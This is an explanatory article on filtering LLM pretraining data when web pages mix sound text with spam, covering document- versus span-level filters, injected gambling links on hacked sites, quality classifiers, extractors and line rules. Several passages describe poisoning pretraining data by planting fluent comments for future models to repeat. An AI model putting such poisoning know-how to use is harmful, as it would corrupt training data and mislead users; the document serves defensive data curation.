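# Filtering Whole Documents or Spans When Web Pages Mix Good Text with Spam

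## Web pages that mix sound text with spam

Most of the text that large language models learn from comes from web pages, and few pages contain only one kind of text. A hospital's page on wound care may also contain a cookie notice, a stranger's comment and a row of casino links that a hacker added to the code. A mixed page is a web page that contains both useful text and spam or other unwanted text. Whoever prepares a training set has to drop such a page, keep it whole or cut out the bad part. Dropping it wastes the good text, and keeping it whole trains the model on the spam. Cutting requires a method that can tell the parts of a page apart and uses little enough computation to run on billions of pages, and every such method makes mistakes.

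### From crawl to training set

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) defines a token as the smallest unit of data for a language model; depending on the software that splits the text, it may be a byte, a character, part of a word or something longer. Developers measure their training sets in tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens.

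About 76% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix came from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies public web pages and gives the copies away. Its collection goes back to 2008, and Albalak and colleagues put it at around 250 billion pages in late 2023. Its November 2026 crawl alone has 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. This is too much for people to read, so software sorts the pages.

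The Olmo 3 pipeline is a convenient example because its developers published it in detail. It first extracts plain text from each page's HTML (the code a browser uses to draw the page), usually leaving out menus and similar elements. It then applies a set of rules. Some remove pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. Others check for stock spam phrases, and a small language detector removes pages that are not in English. Of 252.6 billion documents, about 39 billion passed these filters. The pipeline then removes exact copies, near copies, and long passages that recur across the collection, in that order, which left 9.7 billion documents. Finally, a quality classifier, which is a trained model, scores text by its similarity to chosen good examples. Other developers run the classifier before they remove duplicates.

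Nearly all of these steps can only keep or drop a whole page, but extraction and the removal of repeated passages change its contents.

### Who puts the unwanted text there

Much of the clutter comes from the site itself. Boilerplate is text that a site repeats around its content, such as menus, cookie notices and copyright lines. A model learns little from it, but it isn't written to deceive. Paid sections are more troublesome because they contain advertisements that read like articles. A publisher may rent out part of its site to a marketer who wants to benefit from the publisher's search ranking.

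Google has a spam policy for this practice, commonly known as site reputation abuse. The policy applies when a site publishes third-party content mainly because of the ranking signals the site has already earned with its own content. One of Google's examples is a medical site that hosts a low-quality page about the "best casinos", unrelated to the rest of the site. The policy allows other third-party content, such as comment sections, syndicated news and advertorials that a publication promotes to its own readers. The distinction depends on the purpose of the arrangement, which a filter working from plain text cannot directly observe. Some of the signs that Google's reviewers look for are easier to detect by machine, such as near-identical text on many other sites. Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), reviewers' penalties have not affected results for searchers in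 the European Economic Area since 30 August 2026. For those searchers, Google may instead rank the offending section separately from the rest of the site.

Visitors also add spam to pages through channels meant for them, such as forum threads and blog comments, often without the owner's knowledge. Google calls this user-generated spam. Much of it is SEO spam, meaning text or links placed to raise a site's rank in search engines rather than to inform readers. Google's policy gives the example of a forum post that thanks the author for the information and ends with a string of search terms for pizza in San Diego. Comments are common enough to matter. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) detected them on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. Someone who wants a future model to repeat a claim can also write it in a comment in good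 plain English, where it will look much like any other reader's opinion.

Then there are intruders. Google defines hacked content as "any content placed on a site without permission" through weaknesses in the site's security, and its policy describes several forms that affect a training set in quite different ways:

- Page injection adds whole new spam pages to a sound site. Each of those pages is bad from top to bottom, so a filter can drop it at no cost.
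- Content injection alters pages that already exist, often with links or text that search engines can read and people cannot easily see. This produces mixed pages.
- Redirects send some visitors elsewhere and may leave little or no spam in the page's own text.
- Code injection puts malicious JavaScript into existing pages, and its first victims are the visitors' machines.

Comment spam and hacked links are both injected text, which is text that someone other than the page's author or owner put there. Google's policies apply only to search results, so a page that Google demotes stays on the web, and another organisation's crawler can still copy it.

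### Gambling links on Indonesian university and government sites

For *Just Dork and Crawl*, Zagi, Digdo and Shalannanda (2025) surveyed Indonesian websites for injected gambling content. They searched Google every two hours for nine words typical of illegal gambling promotions, limiting the results to Indonesia's .id addresses. A crawler then visited each result and counted the words. Between 27 May and 25 June 2025, they confirmed gambling content on 346 pages of 147 websites. Two thirds of the pages belonged to universities (117) or government bodies (115). One university page contained the word "slot" 715 times.

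Human visitors often would not have seen the spam. On 51.7% of the pages, the intruders had used HTML that told the browser not to display their text, and on 22.8% they had placed it far outside the visible screen, in one variant fifty million pixels to the left. The text was still in the code, where a crawler could read it. Whether such text enters a training set depends on how the extraction software treats hidden elements.

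The gambling text also disappeared and later returned on 150 of the 346 pages. Among the pages that owners repaired at least once, half had their first repair within about 33 hours. A monthly crawler could therefore copy the same page without spam one month and with it the next, and a list of known bad pages would quickly become outdated.

Attackers probably target universities because the trust that an address like stanford.edu carries can lift their own material in search rankings. The computer scientist Emma Dauterman gave this reason after a similar incident at Stanford. In that case, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford subdomains targeted by black-hat SEO attacks* (2026), hacked pages that redirected visitors to a seller of weight-loss pills ranked high on Google, and a summary by Google's Gemini model listed them as official Stanford websites. University sites are also easy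 to attack because research groups and student clubs run their own parts of them with little central control.

The practice is worldwide, but its size is hard to measure. The security company UpGuard counted 1,799 government and education domains in 77 countries that intruders had probably compromised between 2011 and May 2026. It inferred this from copyright complaints that makers of adult content sent to Google, so the count misses every site whose spam advertised something else. UpGuard acknowledges that part of the steep recent growth in the count reflects better detection.

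Some evidence suggests that this kind of text has reached language models. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, included the names of porn and gambling sites. The name of one Chinese porn site appeared in at least five tokens, and Google had indexed a search-results page on a US National Institutes of Health website that listed the same site. Developers normally build a vocabulary from strings that recur in a large sample of text, so the name was probably frequent in OpenAI's sample. It plausibly came from spam on hijacked pages, but this is an inference. Ordinary cleaning does not remove all spam and promotional text. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) classed 2.23% of lines as promotional or spam in a sample of FineWeb, a public training set that had already been filtered with the usual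 rules.

### Dropping the page or cutting the span

A document-level filter keeps or drops a whole page. A span-level filter removes or masks part of a page and keeps the rest. A span is any stretch of text shorter than the document, from a few tokens to several lines. A masked span stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it.

Albalak and colleagues make the same distinction more formally. Some methods alter the dataset by choosing how many times each document appears in the training set. Zero drops the document, one keeps it, and a higher number repeats it. Other methods alter the data point by changing the text inside the document. On a mixed page, only the second kind can remove the casino links and keep the advice, because the first kind must include or drop both together.

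Document-level filtering is by far the most common kind, as Henriksson and colleagues note, mostly because it takes less computation. A simple rule can quickly remove large volumes of bad text, but it removes good text too. Filtering single lines or characters is more precise but takes far more computation. Crude line rules can also remove good text. For example, a rule that deletes every line containing "javascript" will remove browser error messages, but also sentences from a programming tutorial.

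An invented page makes the choice concrete. It is a hospital advice page of 40 lines and 1,000 tokens, with the following contents.

| Part of the page | Who wrote it | Lines | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound medical advice | The hospital | 36 | 900 |
| Gambling links | An intruder | 3 | 70 |
| Fluent comment recommending a drug brand | A visitor | 1 | 30 |
| Whole page | | 40 | 1,000 |

Suppose a page has 900 tokens of good advice and 100 unwanted tokens, made up of gambling links and a comment. A document-level filter must either drop the page and lose the advice, or keep it and let all 100 unwanted tokens into training. A perfect span-level filter would remove only the unwanted tokens, but the comment is harder to detect than the links. The links use odd vocabulary and don't resemble the rest of the page, while the comment is grammatical, on topic and looks harmless. The comment could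 also do more harm than the links if a model learned to repeat it as medical advice.

### Precision, recall and F1

Filters make two kinds of mistake, removing good text and missing bad text, and researchers usually report them with a pair of measures. Precision is the share of what the filter removed that really was unwanted. Recall is the share of the unwanted text that the filter removed. F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

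F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A filter therefore cannot get a high F1 by deleting almost everything or almost nothing.

Suppose a rule deletes every line containing the word "slot", and the word appears in all three gambling lines on the hospital page and in two lines of the advice about booking an appointment slot. The rule deletes five lines, three of them unwanted, so its precision is 3/5, or 60%. It misses the comment, which is the fourth unwanted line, so its recall is 3/4, or 75%. Its F1 is 0.67.

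The result depends on the unit counted. If the two lost lines of advice have the average 25 tokens each, the rule deleted 120 tokens, 70 of them unwanted. Precision is then 58%, recall is 70% and F1 is 0.64.

The score changes much more with the class the researcher scores. The rule left 35 lines on the page, including 34 of the original 36 sound lines. Scored on clean lines, it has a precision of 97%, a recall of 94% and an F1 of 0.96, although it let through the one line most likely to mislead a patient. Henriksson and colleagues report precision and recall for clean lines, which don't measure how much spam their classifier catches.

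In the Indonesian survey, about a fifth of the pages that the keyword search turned up were false alarms, so its precision was just under 80%. Sixty of the errors came from the word "bet", which the search also found inside "between" and "beta". Its recall is unknown, since nobody has a full list of the hacked pages it should have found. With web text, precision is usually easier to measure than recall. Checking a sample of what a filter removed takes an afternoon, but estimating what it missed means searching everything it kept for text that may be rare and may have been written to blend in.

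## What a whole-document filter does with a mixed page

A document-level filter reduces a page to one number or one yes-or-no answer. Most tests measure a proportion or an average over the whole text. A few lines of spam on a long page hardly change these values, so the page passes with the spam still on it. Other tests are triggered by a single word anywhere on the page, so they can drop a good page because of one bad line.

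### The rules in Olmo 3, step by step

Ettinger and colleagues reported what each step of the Olmo 3 pipeline removed as the pipeline cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, and how much of the computing time each step took.

| Step | Documents removed (billions) | Share of starting pool | Share of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocklists | 2.3 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Length | 103.4 | 40.4% | 8.0% |
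| Symbols | 56.5 | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Repetition within the page | 32.1 | 12.5% | 31.4% |
| Pages that line edits left empty | 7.1 | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| Language other than English | 6.2 | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Too many questionable sentences | 9.3 | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Quality classifiers | 0 | 0% | 24.6% |

The published step counts add up to about 3 billion more than the overall drop, a small discrepancy. The run took about 1,030 hours on large rented servers and cost roughly $11,300, or less than five cents per million pages, which is a baseline for judging the cost of any method that edits pages.

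The invented hospital page passes all of these steps fairly easily. The address test drops pages whose web address contains a banned word or part of one. It can catch a new spam page that an intruder has added to a site if the address includes the casino's name. But the hospital page kept its old address when the links were added, so the test misses it.

Length rules account for nearly half of what the pipeline drops, but they would not remove a page of 1,000 tokens. Spam can also help a page pass these rules. The filter for *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a web collection of 24 trillion tokens, rejects pages with fewer than 50 words. A 40-word stub would fail on its own but would meet the minimum with 70 words of casino text added.

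Repetition rules work better against spam, provided there is a lot of it. The Essential-Web filter rejects a page if its most common two-word phrase makes up more than 20% of the characters, or if repeated ten-word sequences make up more than half. These rules may well catch a page like the Indonesian university's, which contains "slot" 715 times. The gambling links are only 7% of the hospital page, so they would stay far below both limits even if they repeated one phrase throughout.

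The last rule in the Olmo 3 sequence counts a sentence as questionable if it has many capitalised words or matches a list of suspicious patterns. It drops any page that has fewer than five sentences or in which at least 20% of sentences are questionable. If each line of the hospital page is one sentence and all three gambling lines count as questionable, the share is 3/40, or 7.5%. The intruder would have to add ten such lines, rather than three, to the 37 others before the rule dropped the page.

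A developer can set the limit much lower. For academic PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues removed any document in which spam and SEO keywords made up more than 0.4% of the words, so five keywords in a 1,000-word document were enough to remove it. A limit this low would catch many small injections, but it would presumably also remove an honest guide to search rankings.

Another weakness of ratios is that they count the site's own clutter. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of machine-generated text, loosened a standard set of quality rules because footers and other boilerplate made valid pages fail. It also computed the repetition measures on a cleaned copy of each page. The same rules that accept a hospital page with casino links can therefore reject a short, sound page with a long footer.

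### Why a small injection passes a quality classifier

Suppose a page's quality score is roughly the average over its tokens, with 0.9 for sound text and 0.1 for spam. If p is the share of spam, then:

score = 0.9 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p = 0.9 − 0.8p

On the hospital page, 100 of the 1,000 tokens are unwanted, so p is 0.1 and the score is 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter drops the page only when p exceeds 0.5. The intruder could therefore add as much spam as there is medical advice, and the filter would still keep the page.

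Even 0.82 probably overstates the filter's sensitivity, because the calculation counts the visitor's comment as obvious spam. If the comment scores 0.9, like the advice around it, the page gets 0.844.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. A threshold of 0.85 would drop the hospital page, but it would also drop every spam-free page that scores 0.84. The score combines writing quality with the share of the page that is spam, so it's impossible to tell from the score alone whether weak writing or spam lowered it.

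Real classifiers differ from this model in several ways. Many pipelines, including Olmo 3's, use fastText, a small and very fast text classifier. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) describes how fastText gives each word and each short sequence of words a list of numbers, averages those lists over the text, and passes the result to a linear classifier that converts it into a probability. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) proves that any such classifier has an equivalent in which each word has only one number per class.

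A fastText score comes from an average over words, taken before the conversion to a probability. The program effectively averages the log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score. A score of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of about 2.2, and a score of 0.1 to about −2.2. If 10% of a page is spam that scores 0.1 and the rest scores 0.9, the average is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76, which converts back to a score of 0.85.

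The break-even point is still 50% in this case, but only because 0.9 and 0.1 are equally far from 0.5. Words that the classifier strongly associates with bad pages lower the score more. If pure spam scored 0.01, a page would drop to 0.5 when spam filled only 32% of it. If pure spam scored 0.0001, 19% would be enough. Crude spam is easier to catch than the simple model suggests, although the hospital page, with 7% spam, would still pass.

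Some classifiers process only part of a page. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing ways of filtering web text, tested a method that asks a language model whether a document is suitable for training. The best version used only the first 1,024 tokens. Comments usually come at the bottom of a page, so this method would give a long article the same score with or without them.

The threshold is also rarely a fixed score like 0.5. The DataComp-LM pipeline keeps the top 10% of documents by fastText score, so whether a page is kept depends on the other pages in the pool. With a cut-off that strict, a small injection of spam can remove a page that was just above the cut-off but not one well above it.

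Olmo 3 uses the score to decide how many copies of each page go into the training mix, which is why the classifier row in the table shows no removals. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages that remained after duplicate removal into 24 topics, then divided each topic into 20 quality tiers. In their example, the bottom 40% of the data gets no copies and the top 5% gets seven. About 3.15 billion of the 9.67 billion remaining web pages ended up in the final mix. If an excellent page contains a small injection and still reaches the top tier, the model trains on the injected text seven times.

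### C4's word list

C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is an English training set that Google researchers built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Its filter had the opposite fault, dropping any document that contained even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was first written to keep a search engine from suggesting such words as people typed. One listed word in a stranger's comment would have removed the whole hospital page. The list included "sex", so the filter could also have removed the hospital's own page on sexual health, even if that page contained no spam.

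Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the list. C4 has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the list, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The list therefore removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. Removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, and those that stayed averaged about 430. A single-word rule would tend to produce this pattern because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word, whether its author or someone else wrote the word.

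Most of the documents the list removed were not the kind its users wanted to remove. Dodge and colleagues grouped a random sample of 100,000 excluded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The researchers also read 50 of the excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

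The list removed documents in some dialects far more often than in others. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model trained on tweets to assign each document to its most likely dialect. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets will mislabel some web pages, but the gap is too wide for that to be the likely explanation. Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists to filter web data at all.

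Later developers mostly softened the rule. The Essential-Web filter uses the same list but rejects a page only when it contains more than ten listed words, and it skips the check for pages that look like mathematics or code. One bad comment no longer removes a page, although a long page is still more likely than a short one to exceed that limit.

*CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses a different form of the older all-or-nothing logic. It scores each document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and drops any document that falls below the threshold on even one of the four. This step cut 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. Such a rule is more sensitive to a single bad property than an average is. But if each score is a judgement of the whole page, a small amount of injected spam may not lower any of them by much.

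### What a quality classifier rewards

Developers train a quality classifier on examples of good text and ordinary web pages. The DataComp-LM classifier was trained on 200,000 texts of each kind. Its good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers mostly generated by language models, and from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where the researchers took questions with their top-rated answers. The web pages were a random sample. Olmo 3's developers used the same method but added two collections of chatbot conversations to the good examples.

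It would be natural to think that the resulting score measures likeness to the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, showed that this is only half right. An ideal classifier of this type gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) is the probability of the document among the good examples and p_web(x) is its probability among ordinary web pages. A document that is nine times as probable among the good examples scores 0.9. It can earn that ratio by being very typical of the good examples, or by being very untypical of the web.

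They tested this by training models with 350 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on selections of varying strictness from a public web collection. For most choices of good examples, stricter selection improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with most sets of good examples, the models' error in predicting those examples fell at first and then rose as the selection became stricter. With two of the sets, the strictest selections gave a worse result than no selection. If the filter worked by finding text like the good examples, the error should have kept falling.

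In another experiment, they used the classifier to pick the top 20% of the web collection as a new good set. They then trained a second classifier to recognise this set and used it to pick the top 1%. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for a model trained directly on the good set. They conclude that quality filtering is mainly useful for removing bad data at scale, and advise against using it to select a tiny "golden" subset.

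This matters for mixed pages because the classifier penalises text that is typical of its web examples, whether or not it is harmful. Cookie notices are common in those examples and absent from the good ones, so a harmless notice can lower a sound page's score. DataComp-LM took its web examples from an extractor that strips boilerplate more aggressively, and suggests that this might keep the classifier from relying on such "spurious" features. But a helpful-sounding comment about a drug brand resembles a popular Reddit answer, so it could plausibly raise the hospital page's score.

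Format can also affect a page's score more than cleanliness does. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) analyzes the same type of classifier and reports that many texts it scored zero were well written and informative. The classifier had apparently learned to treat news articles, and other texts that don't follow a question-and-answer format, as low quality. A clean news report could therefore rank below a question-and-answer advice page with casino links.

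Some newer pipelines give a page several scores instead of one. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring noise and information separately because a page with a lot of boilerplate can still be worth learning from. The combined score removed 25.8% of web samples and recovered roughly 34% of the high-quality documents that the developer's older rules and classifiers had excluded. This helps recover good pages that contain a lot of clutter, but it doesn't remove the clutter from them.

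*RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, labels each page for commercial bias and for how much of it is real content, with "mixed content" as one of the categories. The labels contribute to a quality score out of 132. If the categories are evenly spaced, a "mixed content" page loses only 6 points compared with a page that is all content. The labels may be more useful than the total score, because a developer could use them to find the pages that need editing.

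### How much to throw away

Losing the good text on a dropped page matters less when there is plenty of other text. Strict filtering clearly helps when there is more than enough, as in two experiments that did not come close to running out of pages. In the DataComp-LM tests, models with 7 billion parameters averaged 41.0 across 22 tasks when trained on the top 10% of documents, 39.8 with the top 15% and 38.7 with the top 20%. *TBDFiltering* (2026) also reports significant gains over random sampling on eight tasks, for models trained on 172 billion tokens.

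Strict filtering may leave too little text for the largest training runs. The full DataComp-LM pipeline keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens, while Olmo 3 trained on as many as 5.9 trillion. A developer who filters this strictly has to repeat text to train on that many tokens.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, a NeurIPS paper, that repeating strictly filtered data is usually better than using more data with looser filtering. They compared ten epochs, or full passes, over the strictly filtered DataComp-LM set with one epoch over the set it came from, which is ten times larger and more loosely filtered. With the same total number of training tokens, the ten epochs gave better results across computing budgets spanning several orders of magnitude.

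To get this result, Fang and colleagues had to increase weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's internal numbers small and makes it less likely to memorise repeated text. A model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.489 after ten epochs at the usual setting and 0.523 with the weight decay doubled. A single pass over the same amount of fresh, strictly filtered text scored 0.550, so repetition still lowered the score. They also warn that if data became much scarcer than computing power, the result would probably reverse, with a couple of passes over the larger set doing better.

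In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) concluded that with enough computing power, "the best data filter is no data filter". They took a random 670 million tokens of extracted Common Crawl text and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of many sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version for as long as it helped. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower prediction error than all five filtered versions. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking four of the five.

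Sufficiently large models even benefited from text that looks worthless. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words in random order, in amounts up to eight times the original text. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except at the largest amount. They attribute this to related words staying together after shuffling, so a model can still learn from a scrambled sentence that "France" and "Paris" are related.

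The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues held the amount of training fixed, while Mohri and colleagues looked for the best result however much computation it took. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens in the DataComp-LM pool without a filter would start to become worthwhile at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. They still expect filtering to matter wherever computing power is the bottleneck, as it is for every developer today.

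Their finding may also not carry over to mixed pages. The junk they added came as whole documents, and a large model can apparently learn to recognise them and handle them separately. When they measured only the first token of each document, where nothing yet shows whether the words are shuffled, the advantage disappeared. On a mixed page, casino links can follow a paragraph of sound advice without warning.

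Their results cover noisy text, and false text is a different problem. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model that sees "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. They argue that such text is rare, and they had a language model check web documents against exam questions in four subjects. For astronomy, it found an average of 2.03 documents that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. But an average over exam subjects is weak evidence about a narrow topic on which someone has planted comments.

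The filters in both studies also kept or dropped whole documents. Some of the benefit of unfiltered text may come from good passages on pages that the filters dropped. A filter that removed only the bad parts of a page might provide that benefit with much less training, but neither study tested this.

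## Cutting text by extraction, line rules and duplicate removal

Most pipelines already cut text from pages using extraction, line rules and duplicate removal, usually without a language model. These steps are meant mainly to remove boilerplate, so they tend to catch spam only when it looks like boilerplate or appears on many pages.

### Text extraction

Common Crawl publishes its pages as raw HTML and as plain text, in files called WET. *Beyond Line-Level Filtering for the Pretraining Corpora of LLMs* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that the WET files are about a sixth the size of the raw ones, which makes them attractive to groups with small budgets. C4's developers started from WET files, but these still contain a lot of menus, advertisements and other clutter.

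In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues tested whether this clutter matters by comparing the WET text with text they extracted from the raw HTML using trafilatura, an open-source program. They filtered both versions only by language. As in their other ablation studies, they trained models with 1.71 billion parameters that differed only in their data. They trained two models on each version, with different random samples and starting values, and averaged the scores on a set of common benchmarks. After about 28 billion tokens, the models trained on trafilatura's text scored clearly higher, although the researchers did not publish error bars.

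Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, compared trafilatura with two other extractors that developers often use for training sets. The three work quite differently:

- **jusText** splits the HTML into blocks and classifies each block as main content or boilerplate. It looks at the block's length, its link density (the share of its text that is inside links) and how many common words such as "the" and "of" it contains. It favours full sentences.
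- **Trafilatura** applies a larger set of hand-written rules and can fall back on other extractors, including jusText. It also tries to keep lists, tables and comments.
- **Resiliparse** applies simple rules about HTML tags and text patterns, and its developers wrote it for speed.

The gambling links on the invented hospital page have a high link density and few common words, so jusText would probably remove them if they formed their own block. If the intruder put them inside a long paragraph of advice, they would probably stay, because jusText classifies each block as a whole. The visitor's comment is a full sentence without links, so it has a good chance of passing as main content, and Trafilatura is designed to keep comments.

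The extractor also affects which pages pass the later filters. Li and colleagues ran the DataComp-LM filters on the output of all three extractors. Only 39% of the pages that passed did so with more than one extractor, probably because a page's score depends on how much clutter the extractor leaves in. They combined the pages that passed with any extractor and got up to 71% more tokens than the standard pipeline, or up to 58% more after another round of duplicate removal.

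Average benchmark scores hardly depended on the extractor. Over three training runs each, models averaged 28.3 with Resiliparse text and 28.6 with trafilatura text, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0. The extractor made a large difference on questions about tables. When Li and colleagues added pages with tables to the training mix, 7-billion-parameter models scored 11.9 on these questions with Resiliparse as the extractor, 3.7 with trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText. jusText generally removes tables, so it might well delete a dosage table from a medical page.

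Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, found a larger gap in average scores. FLUX is a cleaning pipeline from the company BluBridge, and its own extractor, Apex, keeps page regions with dense text and few links. They trained one 530-million-parameter model on each extractor's output.

| Extractor | English tokens (billions) | Average score | Extraction time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 54.6 | 40.9 | 6.6 |
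| Apex | 54.0 | 41.2 | 4.3 |
| Trafilatura | 35.5 | 43.3 | 47.3 |

The results are probably compatible, because Gowtham and colleagues measured the gap before quality filtering and Li and colleagues measured it afterwards. Later filters seem to remove much of what a lenient extractor leaves in. They chose Apex because trafilatura took about eleven times as long and gave a third fewer tokens.

### Extraction with a small language model

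Newer extractors use a trained model instead of hand-written rules. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, describe one called MinerU-HTML, which works in four steps:

1. It deletes elements that rarely hold main content, such as scripts and sidebars, along with most of the HTML's formatting details.
2. It splits the rest into blocks and shortens the long ones, for example by cutting a paragraph to its first 200 characters.
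3. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters labels each block "main" or "other". The software allows no other output, so the model can't add any text.
4. The program takes the full version of each "main" block from the original page and joins them together.

Running the model on every page would take too much compute, so the program groups pages that a site generated from the same template. It runs the model on one page per group, turns the model's labels into rules about position, and applies those rules to the other pages in the group. Ma and colleagues estimate that the model would have to run on only 0.4% of Common Crawl's pages.

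MinerU-HTML's developers tested it on 7,887 web pages on which people had marked the main content. Its F1, based on matching five-word sequences, was 0.82, against 0.64 for trafilatura and 0.62 for Resiliparse. On an older collection of public tests it led trafilatura by only 0.80 to 0.78, so part of the larger gap may come from how the developers defined main content. They also trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 62 billion tokens from each extractor, after filtering the extracted text in the same way. The model trained on MinerU-HTML's text averaged 50.8% across 13 benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for the one trained on trafilatura's.

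Better extraction doesn't necessarily remove more injected text. Ma and colleagues told their annotators to count user comments as main content because people had written them. By that standard, an extractor that deletes the drug comment from the hospital page has made a mistake. The shortcuts could also let spam through. If an intruder adds links after the first 200 characters of a long paragraph, the model may never process them, but they will be in the output if it labels the paragraph "main". On a site with a shared template, the program may apply rules derived from a clean page to a hacked one. It also deletes most of the styling that could show whether a link is hidden from readers.

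### Rules for single lines

C4's developers deleted every line that did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop or question mark. They also deleted very short lines and lines that mentioned JavaScript, cookie policies or terms of use. On the hospital page, the punctuation rule would probably remove all three gambling links and keep the comment. It would also remove the headings and any list items without a full stop.

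Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) used narrower rules to build the RefinedWeb training set. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, they found that many pages still contained stray lines after trafilatura had processed them. Their rules target calls to action, navigation buttons and counters such as "3 likes".

Line rules are still common. The Olmo 3 pipeline uses them. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model for phones, adapted C4's line filters to German.

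The FLUX pipeline has eleven line rules. They remove lines that:

- have fewer than two words, are mostly capital letters, or consist only of numbers or a date;
- contain social media counters, prompts such as "Follow us", or short site phrases such as "Read more";
- look like program code, cookie notices, labels from a form, or navigation menus with items separated by a sign such as a vertical bar.

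In a run on 10,000 Common Crawl files, these rules removed 1.36 billion tokens, more than two thirds of them through the rules on line length and capital letters. None of the eleven rules is specific to spam. They would remove a row of casino links written in capitals or separated by vertical bars, but a line like "best online slots no deposit" would pass all of them.

*ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of rules on the same 18 million pages. Each set includes document-level rules as well as any line rules it has. The scores are average accuracies on 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

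| Rules | Tokens left (billions) | 400M-parameter model | 1.4B-parameter model | 2.8B-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| C4 | 5.1 | 13.7 | 21.4 | 24.1 |
| RefinedWeb | 7.0 | 12.6 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| FineWeb | 5.2 | 14.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 |

The largest model did much worse with C4's rules than with no rules, probably in part because the data repeated more. Training ran for 55.9 billion tokens, which meant about 11 passes over the small amount of text left by C4's rules and about three over the unfiltered text.

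With C4's rules, the 1.4-billion-parameter model improved on commonsense reasoning but fell from 15.7 to 2.3 on reading comprehension. Yu and colleagues also used a language model to classify 5,000 pages, and it classified 31% to 65% of the pages that each rule dropped as worth keeping.

### FineWeb's tests of line rules and page rules

The FineWeb paper tested C4's rules because C4 still beat FineWeb's data on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text. It used the same Common Crawl snapshot as C4, after extraction, basic filtering and duplicate removal, and trained two models for each variant on about 28 billion tokens.

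C4's line-level punctuation rule improved HellaSwag scores more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. A rule on word lengths removed 4.3%, and a rule that drops pages with a curly bracket removed 2.8%. Each gave only a small gain. Applying all the C4 rules except the punctuation rule worked better than the punctuation rule alone and removed only about 7% of tokens. Penedo and colleagues adopted this combination.

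They then looked for page-level rules that might provide a similar benefit at a lower cost. They computed more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse version of the same old crawl, and looked for values that were more common in the worse version. This gave 16 candidate rules, from which they chose three:

| Drop the page if | Share of tokens removed |
|---|---|
| At most 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.14% |
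| At least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.47% |
| At least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.73% |
| Any of the three applies | About 22% |

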